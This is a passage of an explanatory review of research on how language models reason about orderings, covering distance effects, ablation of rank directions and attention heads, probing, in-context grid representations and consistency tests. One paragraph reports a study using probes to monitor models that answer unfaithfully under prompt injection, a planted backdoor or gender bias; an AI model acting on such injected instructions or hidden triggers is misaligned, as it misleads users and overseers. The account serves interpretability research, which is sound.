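The fall in accuracy on new premises does not by itself show that the models joined links. The prompt states the answer for neighbours, so a model could copy those answers and guess the rest, much as the small transformers of Geerts and colleagues did with inner items. Such a model would get every neighbouring pair right and half of the others. The figure of 15 models comes from fitting a straight line through all six distances, including neighbours, and that line would also slope down for a model that copies and guesses.

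A flawed ranking could produce a fall too. Suppose a model ranks the five people while reading but misses one of the four links at random. It would then have two separate pieces of the order and would have to guess about any pair that fell across the gap. A pair d steps apart falls across the gap with probability d/4, so the expected accuracy is

1 − d/8,

or 88, 75, 63 and 50 per cent at distances one to four. A fall with distance is evidence against a complete ranking that the model reads with some noise. It cannot show whether the model joined the links before or after it saw the question.

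The written reasoning is better evidence that the models join premises step by step. A pair d steps apart requires d − 1 joins, and Russin and colleagues counted how many of these Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote in their reasoning. For new premises, both models wrote at least 90 per cent of the joins within 512 tokens at every distance.

The researchers admit that the fall in immediate answers may seem surprising, since the models had processed every premise before answering. They suggest that the fixed number of layers may limit how many dependent steps a model can carry out without writing them out, or that training may not easily teach a one-pass method for long chains. They describe both explanations as speculation.

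### Studies that found the opposite

Russin and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Rane and colleagues and by Wu and Deng, which reported that language models did better on distant pairs even when the order came from the prompt. They do not explain the conflict, but one possible reason is that some models did much better on pairs that included an item near either end, which is why Russin and colleagues used orders of 11 items instead of nine.

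Distant pairs are more likely to include an item near one end of the order, so the models in the earlier studies may only have recognised the ends. To test this, researchers would have to reanalyse the earlier results without the pairs near the ends. Or the models may have ranked the items, as the transformer that Geerts and colleagues first trained on linear regression seems to have done.

Familiar orders also have exceptions. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) found that confidence in comparisons rose with distance for numbers and animal sizes, but not for months or letters. Months and letters are familiar, so familiarity alone doesn't determine whether distance helps. This may be because numbers and animals vary in size, while months and letters only have a place in a sequence. All five familiar orders that Russin and colleagues used were orders of size.

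### When the premises contradict what a model knows

People reason less accurately when premises conflict with their beliefs, which psychologists call a content effect. Lampinen and colleagues reported content effects in language models in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, first released in 2022. Russin and colleagues explain these effects as competition between the two strategies. For example, if the premises imply that a mouse is heavier than a horse, they lead to a different answer than the learned ranks do.

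The second experiment tested this with people. Each question came with eight scrambled statements about the weights of nine animals, and participants had to answer according to the statements. The statements matched the animals' real order by weight for 49 participants and a shuffled order for the other 50.

Accuracy rose with distance when the statements were true and fell with distance when they were shuffled. The median response took 1.9 seconds with true statements and 10.3 seconds with shuffled ones. Few people can read and combine eight statements in two seconds, so many participants who saw true statements probably relied on what they already knew. Their correct answers are therefore weak evidence that they combined the premises.

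In the shuffled group, the correct answer still matched reality for half of the questions. Participants were more accurate on these questions at every distance:

| | Neighbours | Two to six steps apart |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer matches reality | 95% | 83–87% |
| Correct answer conflicts with reality | 76% | 56–61% |

Most of the drop in accuracy was between neighbouring pairs, whose order the statements give directly, and pairs that participants had to infer. Among the inferred pairs, accuracy changed little with distance. Response times fit step-by-step reasoning better, since they increased with distance whether or not the answer matched reality.

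The researchers then gave the 22 language models premises that followed or reversed each of the five real-world orders, which makes 110 combinations of model and order. They told the models to use only the comparisons in the prompt. In 81 of the 110 combinations, immediate answers were still more accurate when the premises matched reality. The real order also interfered more when a model knew it better.

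Written reasoning helped models follow the reversed premises. Accuracy rose with the amount of reasoning in 98 of the 110 combinations, and in 89 it was at least 10 percentage points higher after 1,024 tokens of reasoning than when the models answered immediately. The models usually needed more tokens for distant pairs than for neighbours.

These results show that learned facts interfere with answering from the premises, but they do not show that the models relied only on learned ranks. A model that did would get most reversed questions wrong and score well below 50 per cent. The small transformers scored that low, but the language models rarely fell far below chance. The conflict seems to have made the language models unreliable more often than it made them give the real-world answer.

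Prior knowledge can also enter the written steps. In one example, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had to reason from premises that reversed the populations of US states. It built two correct chains, then joined them by asserting that Texas has more people than Kansas. This is true in reality, but the premises implied the opposite.

### Disabling one method at a time

If the two strategies use different parts of a network, it should be possible to damage one and leave the other working. For the geometric strategy, Russin and colleagues looked for a rank direction, meaning the direction in a network's internal states that best tracks where an item stands in a familiar order. If a is the position of an item's state h along that direction v, the intervention changes the state to

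h′ = h + (a′ − a)v.

Setting a′ to zero erases the rank, and setting it to −a reverses the order. For the algebraic strategy, the researchers identified the attention heads that attended most to the relevant premises while the model reasoned in writing, and replaced the output of those heads with its average.

In the small transformers, erasing the rank direction reduced accuracy on the familiar order but left accuracy after written reasoning largely intact. Disabling two of the 32 heads reduced accuracy after written reasoning but left accuracy on the familiar order largely intact. Erasing the rank direction in Qwen3-32B or disabling 32 of its 4,096 heads produced the same pattern, while erasing a random direction or disabling random heads had little effect. These results are good evidence that recalling a familiar order and working through premises in writing depend on largely separate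 mechanisms.

It is weaker evidence that Qwen3-32B answers by comparing ranks along a line. If it did, reversing the order should have reversed its answers. This happened in the small transformers, but Qwen3-32B's accuracy did not fall below chance. When the researchers wrote an unrelated order along the direction, the model's immediate answers moved only slightly towards that order. The model seems to need the information along this direction, but it may also hold information about rank elsewhere or compare items in a more complicated way.

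The experiments on Qwen3-32B also did not test how either intervention affects an immediate answer about people introduced only in the prompt, which is the case closest to the height example. They tested the effects on immediate answers about familiar items, with no premises or with reversed ones, and on written reasoning about reversed and new premises.

### How training shapes the choice

Both methods help a model predict ordinary text. Brazil has more people than Belgium in every document that compares them, so remembering their order is useful. Ben is taller than Dee in some stories and shorter in others, so remembering their order from one story would not help with the next.

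To test this idea, Russin and colleagues trained small transformers on 100 orders of the same items, with a different cue for each order. The frequency of the m-th most common order was proportional to m^(−α). When α is 0, all orders are equally common, and when α is 10, nearly all training examples use the same one.

As α rose, the networks got better at recalling familiar orders and worse at working out new ones. With α between 2 and 4, they did well at both. In that range, the most common order makes up about 61 to 92 per cent of the training examples, so a network can learn it thoroughly and still see enough variety to learn a general method. The researchers could not vary the training data of large language models in this way.

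The two methods may also compete during learning. In 2006, Michael Frank, one of Russin's co-authors, reported that people did better on pairs they had not seen if they had learned the order after taking midazolam, a drug that temporarily impairs explicit memory. Each group had only 11 people. In the new study, the researchers disabled the premise-reading heads while small transformers were learning an order, and these networks also did better on unseen pairs. However, disabling random heads also helped somewhat, and the researchers had chosen the training settings after looking at three of the ten networks.

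### When written steps make answers worse

The experiments on ordering suggest that written reasoning helps most when items are far apart, but Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, found that it can reduce accuracy when a problem takes very many steps. They built a set of more than 23 million statements in propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "if … then"), each with a proof that it was true or false. They trained some language models to write the proof before giving a verdict and others to give the verdict immediately. They trained the models on problems with proofs up to the median length and tested them on problems with longer proofs.

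The title compares problem sets to loaves of bread. A round boule stands for a set with many different problems that each take relatively few steps, and a long, thin baguette stands for a set with less variety but often longer proofs. Models that wrote proofs usually did better on the boule sets, while models that answered immediately did better on the baguette sets.

The gap between immediate answers and written proofs was largest on problems based on the pigeonhole principle, under which at least one hole must contain two or more pigeons if there are more pigeons than holes. Proofs for these problems can be exponentially long. A model with 7 billion weights scored as much as 50 percentage points higher on them when it answered immediately than when it wrote a proof. Tong and colleagues found that models writing proofs often failed because they never reached a verdict.

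This does not contradict the gains that Russin and colleagues found, because their hardest questions were only six steps long and 1,024 tokens were usually enough. A longer chain of reasoning gives a model more chances to make an error, as in the calculation with 0.95 per step, so for a long enough order, writing out every step could be less reliable than answering immediately. Tong and colleagues also studied transitive inference in small transformers, varying the length and number of separate orders, and report a similar trade-off.

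The models may have given better immediate answers without carrying out the steps internally. One of the baguette-shaped sets only required a model to check whether a proposition appeared among others joined by "or", which it can do without constructing a proof. The models also learned from proofs that a search program had generated, including dead ends. Tong and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to reasoning models that learn through reinforcement to write their own chains of thought.

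### A mixture within one model

If the familiarity view is right, a tester can predict which method a model will use from whether the model already knows the items. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that a model instead contains a less orderly "motley mix" of mechanisms, with principled methods alongside shallow heuristics. A correct answer to one problem therefore doesn't show which mechanism produced it, and a model that reasons soundly about one pair of people might use a shortcut for the next pair.

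Several results fit this description better than they fit a simple switch between methods. Three of the 18 language models did not show the expected combination of distance effects. In the family experiments by Qin and colleagues, a model seemed to switch methods between questions about the same altered memory. Familiarity can't explain this, because the names and relations were the same. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct mixed the methods in its mistake about Texas, joining premises step by step but taking one of the links from world knowledge.

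People were not consistent either. In the animal experiment, some participants given true statements answered slowly, and even more slowly for distant pairs, as if they were working through the statements. Some given shuffled statements answered quickly at every distance and may have relied on what they already knew about animals. The group averages therefore don't show that some people in each group used the other method.

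## Whether information that can be read out of a model is used by it

Even if a probe can read the full height ranking of Ana, Ben, Cal, Dee and Eve from a model's internal states, and the model correctly answers that Ben is taller than Dee, this doesn't show that the model used the ranking to answer. It might have joined two stored links or followed a shortcut. The ranking would then be an inert representation, meaning information that a probe can read but that doesn't affect the answer.

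Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, call a representation "deployable" for a given prompt if it helps cause the response to that prompt. Otherwise, it is inert for that prompt. The same ranking could therefore be inert for one question and deployable for another.

*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) notes that probes had found information about the state of the world in models reading simple procedural texts. The paper tested the models' predictions instead, and the results suggested that the models either did not capture that state or did not use it.

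### How a probe can succeed for the wrong reason

A probe can score well simply because one answer is nearly always right. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) trained 100 probes, one for each object that might be in a box, on texts about seven boxes with up to three objects each. Probes that always answered "not present" would be right about any one box at least 97 per cent of the time. Even if only the objects mentioned in the text are counted, seven full boxes hold 21 objects, so "not present" is still right for 18 of the 21, or 86 per cent. According to the paper, its accuracy figures may be too high for this reason.

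A probe can also learn the answers during its own training instead of reading them out of the model. If Ana is the tallest person in every training prompt, the probe only has to recognise the name "Ana" to report her rank. To detect this, a tester can assign each name an arbitrary number and train a second probe of the same design to predict it. If the second probe learns the numbers as easily as the first learned the ranks, the first probe's success reveals little about the model. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed controls of this kind in 2019.

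A probe that passes this control may still be detecting a different property that correlates with the one of interest. Researchers can test for this by training the same kind of probe on a much simpler representation of the text, such as fixed word vectors, and checking how much of its accuracy remains.

Only an intervention can show that the model uses the information, but interventions can mislead too. An answer may get worse because the edit generally damaged the model's internal states, so researchers compare the edit with a random one of the same size. An answer may stay the same because the model holds another copy of the information, or because later layers restore what the edit removed. The most convincing result is a specific new answer that the hypothesis predicted, as when Qin and colleagues recombined internal states and the model then treated Beth's daughter as Eve's.

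A failed probe is not conclusive either. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* found that Llama-3.1-70B did not encode the overall state of the boxes at the final token. The information could still be at earlier tokens, where the model can retrieve it through attention.

### How much word associations can explain

Many claims about internal world models rest on facts that models learned in training, such as where cities are. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested whether the evidence for such claims requires a language model. He reran the analyses behind four published findings with static word vectors, which are built from how often words appear near each other in a large collection of text. Each word has the same vector wherever it appears. To represent a name or a sentence, he averaged the vectors of its words, which discards their order.

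Two of the findings come from a 2024 study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who used probes on Llama-2 to predict the coordinates of places and the years historical figures died. Barenholtz used their lists of about 40,000 places and 38,000 people. He also tried vectors from a system that gives each Wikipedia article its own fixed vector, so two places with the same name have different vectors.

The table shows his results for the places and people that have such an article vector. R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

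| | R², latitude / longitude | R², year of death | Median error, places | Median error, deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.54 | 3,480 km | 175 years |
| Article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.80 | 2,448 km | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.74 | 1,192 km | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.82 | 758 km | 84 years |

Fixed vectors thus reproduce much of the original evidence. Barenholtz says the article vectors match Pythia on places. They do in R², but Pythia's typical error is half as large. The article vectors also have an advantage because each name is already matched to the right place or person, while a language model has to work out which one the name refers to.

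Barenholtz argues that the language models' remaining advantage comes mostly from assigning places to the right country and people to the right century. A predictor given only the country reaches an R² of 0.96 for latitude, so a high score does not require anything like a map. Within countries, Llama-2's predictions correlated only weakly with true latitude (0.35), although the correlation was much lower for the averaged word vectors (0.06).

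One of his checks suggests that Llama-2 contains more detailed information than this. He removed everything from its internal states that a linear function of the country could predict, then trained a new probe on the rest. The correlations within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. When he also removed what the static vectors could predict, they were still 0.46 and 0.39. Word associations of the kind he tested therefore don't account for most of the ordering within countries. But when probes were trained without one continent, their predictions for places there were less accurate than using the continent's average position for every place, so no representation worked as a general map.

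The other two findings concern pain and emotion. Tagliabue and colleagues had reported that each of 25 language models has a direction that separates descriptions of pain from other sentences. With static vectors, a randomly chosen pain sentence scored above a randomly chosen control sentence 85 to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 91 to 100 per cent for the language models. The language models also reliably separated pain from intense positive experiences, whereas the static vectors scored only 66 to 71 per cent.

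The original evidence on emotion came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and stories that convey a feeling without naming it. Those stories are not public, so Barenholtz used stories that another model had written from the same instructions. Static vectors identified the right emotion out of 12 in 41 to 51 per cent of them, compared with 8 per cent for random guessing. Banning the word "grief" from a story does not remove the other words that tend to appear in stories about grief.

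Barenholtz's comparison concerns only what a probe can read, whereas the pain and emotion studies also reported that changing the internal states changed the models' behaviour. Barenholtz does not conclude that language models lack world models.

His objection applies much less to premises in a prompt. The original height premises and the alternative set in which Dee is taller than Ben contain exactly the same words, so the averages of their static word vectors are identical, and the static vector for "Ben" is the same in both. A probe that tells the two sets apart must therefore be reading something that the model computed from word order. For such premises, it is harder to establish whether the model uses the information than whether it has it.

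### A grid that models encode but rarely use

In 2025, Core Francisco Park and colleagues found that models can learn the layout of an invented space from a prompt. They placed unrelated words on a grid and took a random walk between neighbouring squares. The prompt listed only the words on the walk. As the list grew longer, the models' internal states for the words came to mirror the grid, with words on neighbouring squares getting similar vectors.

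Lepori and colleagues replicated this in four open models with 4 to 27 billion weights, using grids of 16 or 25 words. They also used lines of 16 or 25 words, for which they listed random pairs of neighbouring words instead of a walk. Such a list resembles the scrambled height premises with the words "is taller than" removed.

To measure how well the vectors mirror the layout, they used Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between neighbours. They divided this by the squared distances between all pairs:

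E = Σ Aᵢⱼ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / Σ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where hᵢ is the vector for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Without the division, a model could reach a low energy just by making all its vectors alike.

Suppose a model represents each of the five people by a single number, with Ana, Ben, Cal, Dee and Eve at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The four pairs who are neighbours in height are each 1 apart, so their squared distances add up to 4. The squared distances of all ten pairs add up to 50, so the energy is 4/50, or 0.08. If the model had placed them in the order Ana, Cal, Eve, Ben, Dee, the neighbours in height would be 3, 2, 3 and 2 apart. Their squared distances would add up to 26, and the energy would be 26/50, or 0.52. If everyone were equally far from everyone else, which takes more than one dimension, the energy would be 0.40.

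Low energy shows that the vectors reflect which words are neighbors on the grid, but it doesn't show why. Attention mixes information from recent words into each vector, and the recent words in a random walk are mostly close by on the grid. Some of the similarity between neighboring words' vectors might therefore come from reading the walk, even if the model hasn't built a map for later use.

Lepori and colleagues first asked the models for a valid next word in the walk. The models did this reliably when the walk began their own reply and they only had to continue it. They did poorly when the walk was in the user's message, where a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer. The internal states mirrored the layout about equally well in both cases, so a worse representation can't explain the difference. Success at continuing the walk doesn't prove that the models used the layout, though,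 because they could succeed by repeating a word that had followed the current one earlier in the walk.

In the harder task, the models received a walk followed by examples of a rule, such as moving two squares down the grid. Each example gave a starting word and the word the rule leads to. The models had to apply the rule to a new word. On the 4-by-4 grid, they were right about 40 per cent of the time, whether the rule moved one square down or two.

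Guessing does almost as well. For the one-square rule, a model can pick any word that appeared next to the starting word in the walk. Twelve squares have a square below them. Two of these are corners with two neighbours, six are on an edge with three, and four are inside the grid with four. The expected accuracy is

(2 × 1/2 + 6 × 1/3 + 4 × 1/4)/12 = 1/3.

The same guess is right 53 per cent of the time on a line of 16 words.

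This guess doesn't work for the two-square rule, but a model can instead rule out every word it has seen in the examples or the question. The rule has eight possible examples on a 4-by-4 grid, and the prompt gave six of them. Those six use 12 of the 16 words, and the new starting word is a thirteenth. Guessing among the remaining three is also right a third of the time, so the models' 40 per cent accuracy is weak evidence that they used the grid at all.

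When Lepori and colleagues gave models the coordinates of every word, some scored above 75 per cent on the 4-by-4 grid. Those models could work out the rule from examples, so their difficulty was in using what they had learned about the grid from the walk. Their internal vectors for the same words also matched the grid less closely in the examples than in the walk, which suggests that the models did not carry the layout over to the new task, and longer walks did not help.

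Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations are largely inert. They infer this from the models' failures and from the weaker structure in the examples. They did not test it by removing the grid from the internal states to see whether performance fell further.

They also tested four closed models that reason in writing: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. Several did much better than the open models on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models were almost always right when given explicit coordinates. They also often recognised that a walk came from a 4-by-4 or 5-by-5 grid, though a description counted as correct even if it put the words in the wrong squares. Because outsiders can't inspect these models' internal states, it is unclear whether the models failed to encode the grid or failed to use it. All four date from 2025, and newer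 models may do better.

### Demonstrations from other grids

Solved examples can improve accuracy on the two-square task. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the task on several types of grid. Before the test problem, they inserted up to 32 demonstrations, each with its own walk, examples of the rule and a correct answer. The words were fruits, and every demonstration put them on different squares, so a model could not copy a location from one demonstration to the next. Accuracy still rose in all nine models. It also rose when the demonstrations used a different type of grid from the test problem.

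The demonstrations did not make the grid easier to read from the internal states. Matsutani and colleagues used a probe that reduces each word's vector h to a few numbers z, usually two, which serve as coordinates. It then estimates the probability that words u and v are neighbours as

p = σ(β − ‖zᵤ − zᵥ‖²),

where β is a threshold learned in training and σ converts any number into a probability. Words with nearby coordinates thus count as likely neighbours. This probe did about equally well with no demonstrations and with 32. Dirichlet energy hardly changed either.

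The location of the information within the vectors changed. The vectors in Qwen3-4B have 2,560 dimensions, and the probe for an ordinary grid reads only a two-dimensional part of that space, called a subspace. Probes trained on prompts with demonstrations could not correctly read the grid from prompts without them. The more two sets of prompts differed in their number of demonstrations, the less their probes' subspaces overlapped. Matsutani and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations move the grid to a subspace from which the model can use it.

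They tested this by removing the grid from the vectors of the words in the final walk:

h′ = h − Π(h − h̄),

where h̄ is the average vector over all the words and Π keeps only the part that lies in the probe's subspace. After this step, every word has the same value along the directions that the probe was reading. The researchers repeated the procedure for 20 rounds, because one round left other traces of the grid behind. For comparison, they removed an equally large part of the vectors along random directions.

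These results for Qwen3-4B on the 4-by-4 grid show how far the log probability of the correct answer fell. A fall of 0.1 makes the answer about 10 per cent less likely.

| | No demonstrations | 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the grid | 0.117 | 0.106 |
| Removing random directions | 0.221 | 0.052 |

Removing the grid did no more harm with demonstrations than without them. It did more harm only relative to removing random directions, which became much less damaging. This relative harm increased in all 15 combinations of model and grid, and the increase was statistically significant in 12. But the absolute harm from removing the grid increased in only eight of the 15, while the harm from removing random directions fell in all of them. With 16 demonstrations, removing the grid did more harm than removing random directions in nine of the 15. This is moderate evidence that demonstrations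 lead models to rely more on the grid, and the effects are small.

Much of the gain in accuracy also comes from learning to rule out words that the demonstrations have already used. When Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the final walk, which destroys the information about neighbours, the Qwen3 models did nearly as well as before. Elimination therefore explains most of the improvement in these models, which are the ones whose internal states the study examined most closely.

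The clearest evidence that demonstrations help models use the grid comes from closed models, which the researchers told to answer without explaining. GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80 per cent accuracy with 32 demonstrations. Shuffling the walk clearly lowered the closed models' scores, a difference that elimination can't produce. However, the researchers could not probe or intervene on these models, so nobody has shown that a change of subspace explains their success.

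Whether a model uses a representation therefore depends on the prompt. A model might encode the ranking of the five people and fail to use it for an unusual question, then use it after seeing similar questions about other people. Its answer to a single question doesn't show that it can never use the ranking or that it can use it for every question.

The demonstrations come before the final walk, so they can shape how the model encodes that walk, just as a question placed before the premises can shape how it encodes them. The study therefore suggests that models can form a representation suited to a task shown in advance. It doesn't show that a representation formed without such cues can be used for a new task.

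### Answers that depart from the internal states

Other studies have found accurate information inside models that gave wrong answers. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) used probes to decode internal states into logical statements. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", for example, the probes are meant to recover WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). They trained the probes on simple template sentences, but the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations.

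Feng and colleagues then examined three situations in which models answer unfaithfully: when the prompt contains an injected instruction, when the model has a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour), and when gender bias might lead the model to answer that Laura is the nurse. In all three, the decoded statements still matched the text when the models' answers did not.

The grid experiments suggest that models may be unable to apply what they have encoded. Here, a simpler explanation is that an injected instruction or a stereotype outweighed the encoded information. The models may well use the same information about Greg when neither interferes. The probes also recovered facts that the text states outright, using a fixed list of possible properties, and the examples did not require the models to combine premises.

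Noticing that a story contradicts itself does require combining statements. In *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, De Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on 25 pairs of short stories, most of them from earlier research on human readers. In one pair, Mary has been a strict vegetarian for ten years in one story and has never worried about her diet in the other. She later orders a cheeseburger and fries in both.

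A probe at the end of the cheeseburger sentence correctly identified which version the model was reading in 80 to 96 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The models' own ratings separated the two versions poorly. On a scale from 1 to 7, Qwen2.5-7B gave the coherent stories an average of 6.63 and the incoherent ones 6.61. Llama-3.1-70B had the largest gap, with averages of 6.47 and 4.61. The problem persisted in two models that reason in writing, and one of them sometimes treated harmless details as contradictions.

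All six models assigned the cheeseburger sentence, and the corresponding sentences in other stories, a lower probability on average in the incoherent version, so the conflict affected their next-word predictions, though it had little effect on their ratings. By the end of the story, the probe's accuracy had fallen to between 60 and 82 per cent. The models may have lost the information about the conflict, or it may have remained at the earlier sentence and not been used to answer the rating question.

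It is less certain that the probe was detecting incoherence. De Langis and colleagues suspected it might be detecting surprise, so they added a version in which Mary's friend Joan only believes that Mary is a vegetarian, because she misunderstood a conversation. The cheeseburger is still surprising in this version, but it no longer contradicts anything. Probes separated this version from the incoherent one with only 41 to 64 per cent accuracy.

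Surprise doesn't fully explain the results either. If the probes were detecting surprise, they should have distinguished the story with the misunderstanding from the ordinary coherent story, in which the cheeseburger is unsurprising. They were right only 43 to 54 per cent of the time, close to chance. The probes may have been detecting some mixture of the two, or 25 stories may be too few to tell.

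The models seemed more sensitive to conflicts with common knowledge, such as rain in the desert, than to conflicts with a character's traits, such as Mary's diet. People's reading times showed no sign of a similar difference. Facts about deserts are already in a model's weights, but Mary's diet comes only from the text. A probe that detects a conflict with common knowledge is therefore weaker evidence that the model has combined the statements it was given than a probe that detects a conflict with a character's traits.

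## What unexpected follow-up questions can show

A model can find the tallest of the five people without ordering them, because Ana is the only one who is never the shorter person in a premise. That rule doesn't help if the next question is how many people come between Ana and Dee in height. A shortcut like this works for one kind of question, whereas a representation of the situation should also help with unexpected ones. Testers can therefore use unexpected follow-up questions to look for shortcuts in any model, even one whose internal states they can't inspect.

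*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that an exam can test people with a few questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few examples reveal the mistake. If models misunderstand things in other ways, the same questions may not be enough to test them.

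Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. Even after a correct definition, they failed 40 per cent of the time when producing examples and equally often when editing them. They also misclassified a little over a quarter of examples. (The paper gives this rate as 0.55, on a scale where guessing scores 1.) The models date from 2024 and early 2025, but the results are a good reason to ask several kinds of question.

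### Five follow-ups about the same people

Suppose the first question is who is tallest, and the model answers "Ana". A tester could then ask the following.

| Follow-up | Right answer | Chance of guessing it |
|---|---|---|
| Is Dee taller than Ben? | No | 1 in 2 |
| How many people come between Ana and Dee in height? | Two | 1 in 4 |
| Cal leaves. What is the order of the others, from tallest to shortest? | Ana, Ben, Dee, Eve | 1 in 24 |
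| Suppose the last premise had been "Eve is taller than Ana". Who would be in the middle? | Eve | 1 in 5 |
| Fay arrives, and she is taller than Cal. Is she taller than Dee? Is she taller than Ben? | Yes; the premises leave it open | 1 in 9 |

Ben and Dee are the only unstated pair whose order can't be worked out with the shortcut about Ana and Eve. Cal's departure is a harder test than it looks, because both premises that connect Ben to Dee mention Cal, and a model that disregards every premise about Cal is left with two unconnected pairs. The changed premise turns the order into Cal, Dee, Eve, Ana, Ben, so a model that keeps using the old order will answer "Cal". The two questions about Fay belong together because a model that always answers "can't tell" will get one of them wrong, and a model that never gives that answer will get the other wrong.

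Another check is to describe the same order in different sentences and see whether the answers change. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) applied this idea to seating puzzles. Most of the language models it tested could solve a puzzle when the statements fixed the whole seating plan, but none scored above 40 per cent on a measure of whether a model treats different sets of statements alike when they lead to the same situation.

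### Choices in asking them

The question should come after the premises, because a model that sees the question first can encode the premises to suit it. Moving the question can also change accuracy for reasons unrelated to the premises. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) gave models that process images and text the same content with the question either first or last. When the question came first, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 8.1 percentage points lower on one benchmark, and an older model, LLaVA-1.5, answered "Yes" every time. These results may not carry over to text alone, but they are a reason to keep the question in the same place throughout a test.

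The tester can ask the follow-ups one after another or put each in a fresh copy of the conversation. In a single conversation, every answer becomes part of the text. Once the model has listed Ana, Ben, Dee and Eve in order, it can answer later questions from that list, and any errors in the list will carry over into those answers. Fresh copies avoid this problem because each contains the same premises, first question and first answer, plus only one follow-up. All the follow-ups then draw on the same stored states. The first answer should be a single word so that it adds as little as possible to the text.

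The tester should use invented names whose alphabetical order doesn't match the order of heights. The tester should also vary the order of the premises between trials, because Zhou found that models locate a fact partly by its place in a list.

Written reasoning changes what the test measures. A model that is allowed to write before answering can work out the whole order after it reads the follow-up, so a correct answer shows that it can combine the premises but not that it had done so before the follow-up. If the model must answer immediately, a failure may only mean that it had too few layers to finish the calculation. It is best to run both versions, but many current models reason before they answer unless the tester turns this off.

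A model might also get the order right but miscount the people between Ana and Dee. The tester can check for this by giving the model the five names in order and asking the same question. A model that still fails has trouble with the question itself. *WorldSense* (Benchekroun, Dervishi and colleagues, 2023) used a control of this kind, replacing scrambled statements about objects in a row with a list from left to right. Asking each question in both directions ("taller" and "shorter", or with the names exchanged) reveals a model that tends to answer "yes".

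### Coherence as well as accuracy

A model that has stored the whole order in reverse gets every pair wrong, but its answers are still consistent with a single order. The consistency of a model's answers can therefore be more informative than their accuracy.

Suppose the tester asks about all ten pairs, each in a fresh copy. Each answer can go either way, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of answers. Five people can stand in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, and each order produces a different pattern. The other 904 patterns contain a circle, such as Ben taller than Cal, Cal taller than Dee, and Dee taller than Ben. Random answers would fit some order only about 12 per cent of the time.

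Now suppose that a model has no single order and gets each pair wrong with a probability of 0.1, independently of the others. Any particular pattern with k wrong answers has the probability

0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁻ᵏ.

How often the answers will fit some order depends on how many orders differ from the true one in exactly k pairs. Four orders differ in one pair, because a single wrong answer fits an order only if it swaps two neighbours. If the model's one mistake is to put Eve above Ana, the answers form a circle and fit no order. For k from 0 to 10, the counts are 1, 4, 9, 15, 20, 22, 20, 15, 9, 4 and 1, which add up to 120.

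| Wrong answers | Possible patterns | Patterns that fit an order | Share of all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 34.9% |
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 15.5% |
| 2 | 45 | 9 | 3.9% |
| 3 | 120 | 15 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 210 | 20 | 0.1% |

The last column multiplies the number of fitting patterns by the probability of each. Patterns with five or more mistakes add almost nothing to the total, so the answers of a model with independent errors should fit some order in about 55 per cent of trials. The answers of a model that reads them all off one order should fit in nearly every trial. If that order always has two neighbouring items swapped, this model is also right 90 per cent of the time, so accuracy alone can't distinguish the two. Checking whether the answers fit an order in each of 20 trials could, because the model with independent errors would pass all 20 less than once in 100,000 attempts.

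The difference is greatest in trials that contain a mistake. If errors are independent, only 31 per cent of those trials fit an order, but nearly all of them should fit if the model reads its answers from one order.

A model that uses shortcuts can score well and still fail this test. The two rules that would get 95 per cent of these pairs right don't settle whether Ben or Dee is taller, so the model has to guess. Half the time it will guess Dee, which contradicts the stated links through Cal, and its answers won't fit any single order. However, a model that ranks people alphabetically by name will always give consistent answers, so the tester also has to check that the order changes when the premises do.

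Real errors are unlikely to be independent. For *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) repeatedly asked seven open models to compare pairs drawn from 50 items. Some comparisons had no right answer, such as which of two jokes is funnier. Others were factual, such as which of two cities has more people or which of two isotopes has the longer half-life.

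Suppose a model's choices come from one order plus independent noise. If it chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it should choose A over C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. In nearly every case, the models broke this rule more than chance would explain, even when the researchers compared only answers to the same wording with the options in the same order.

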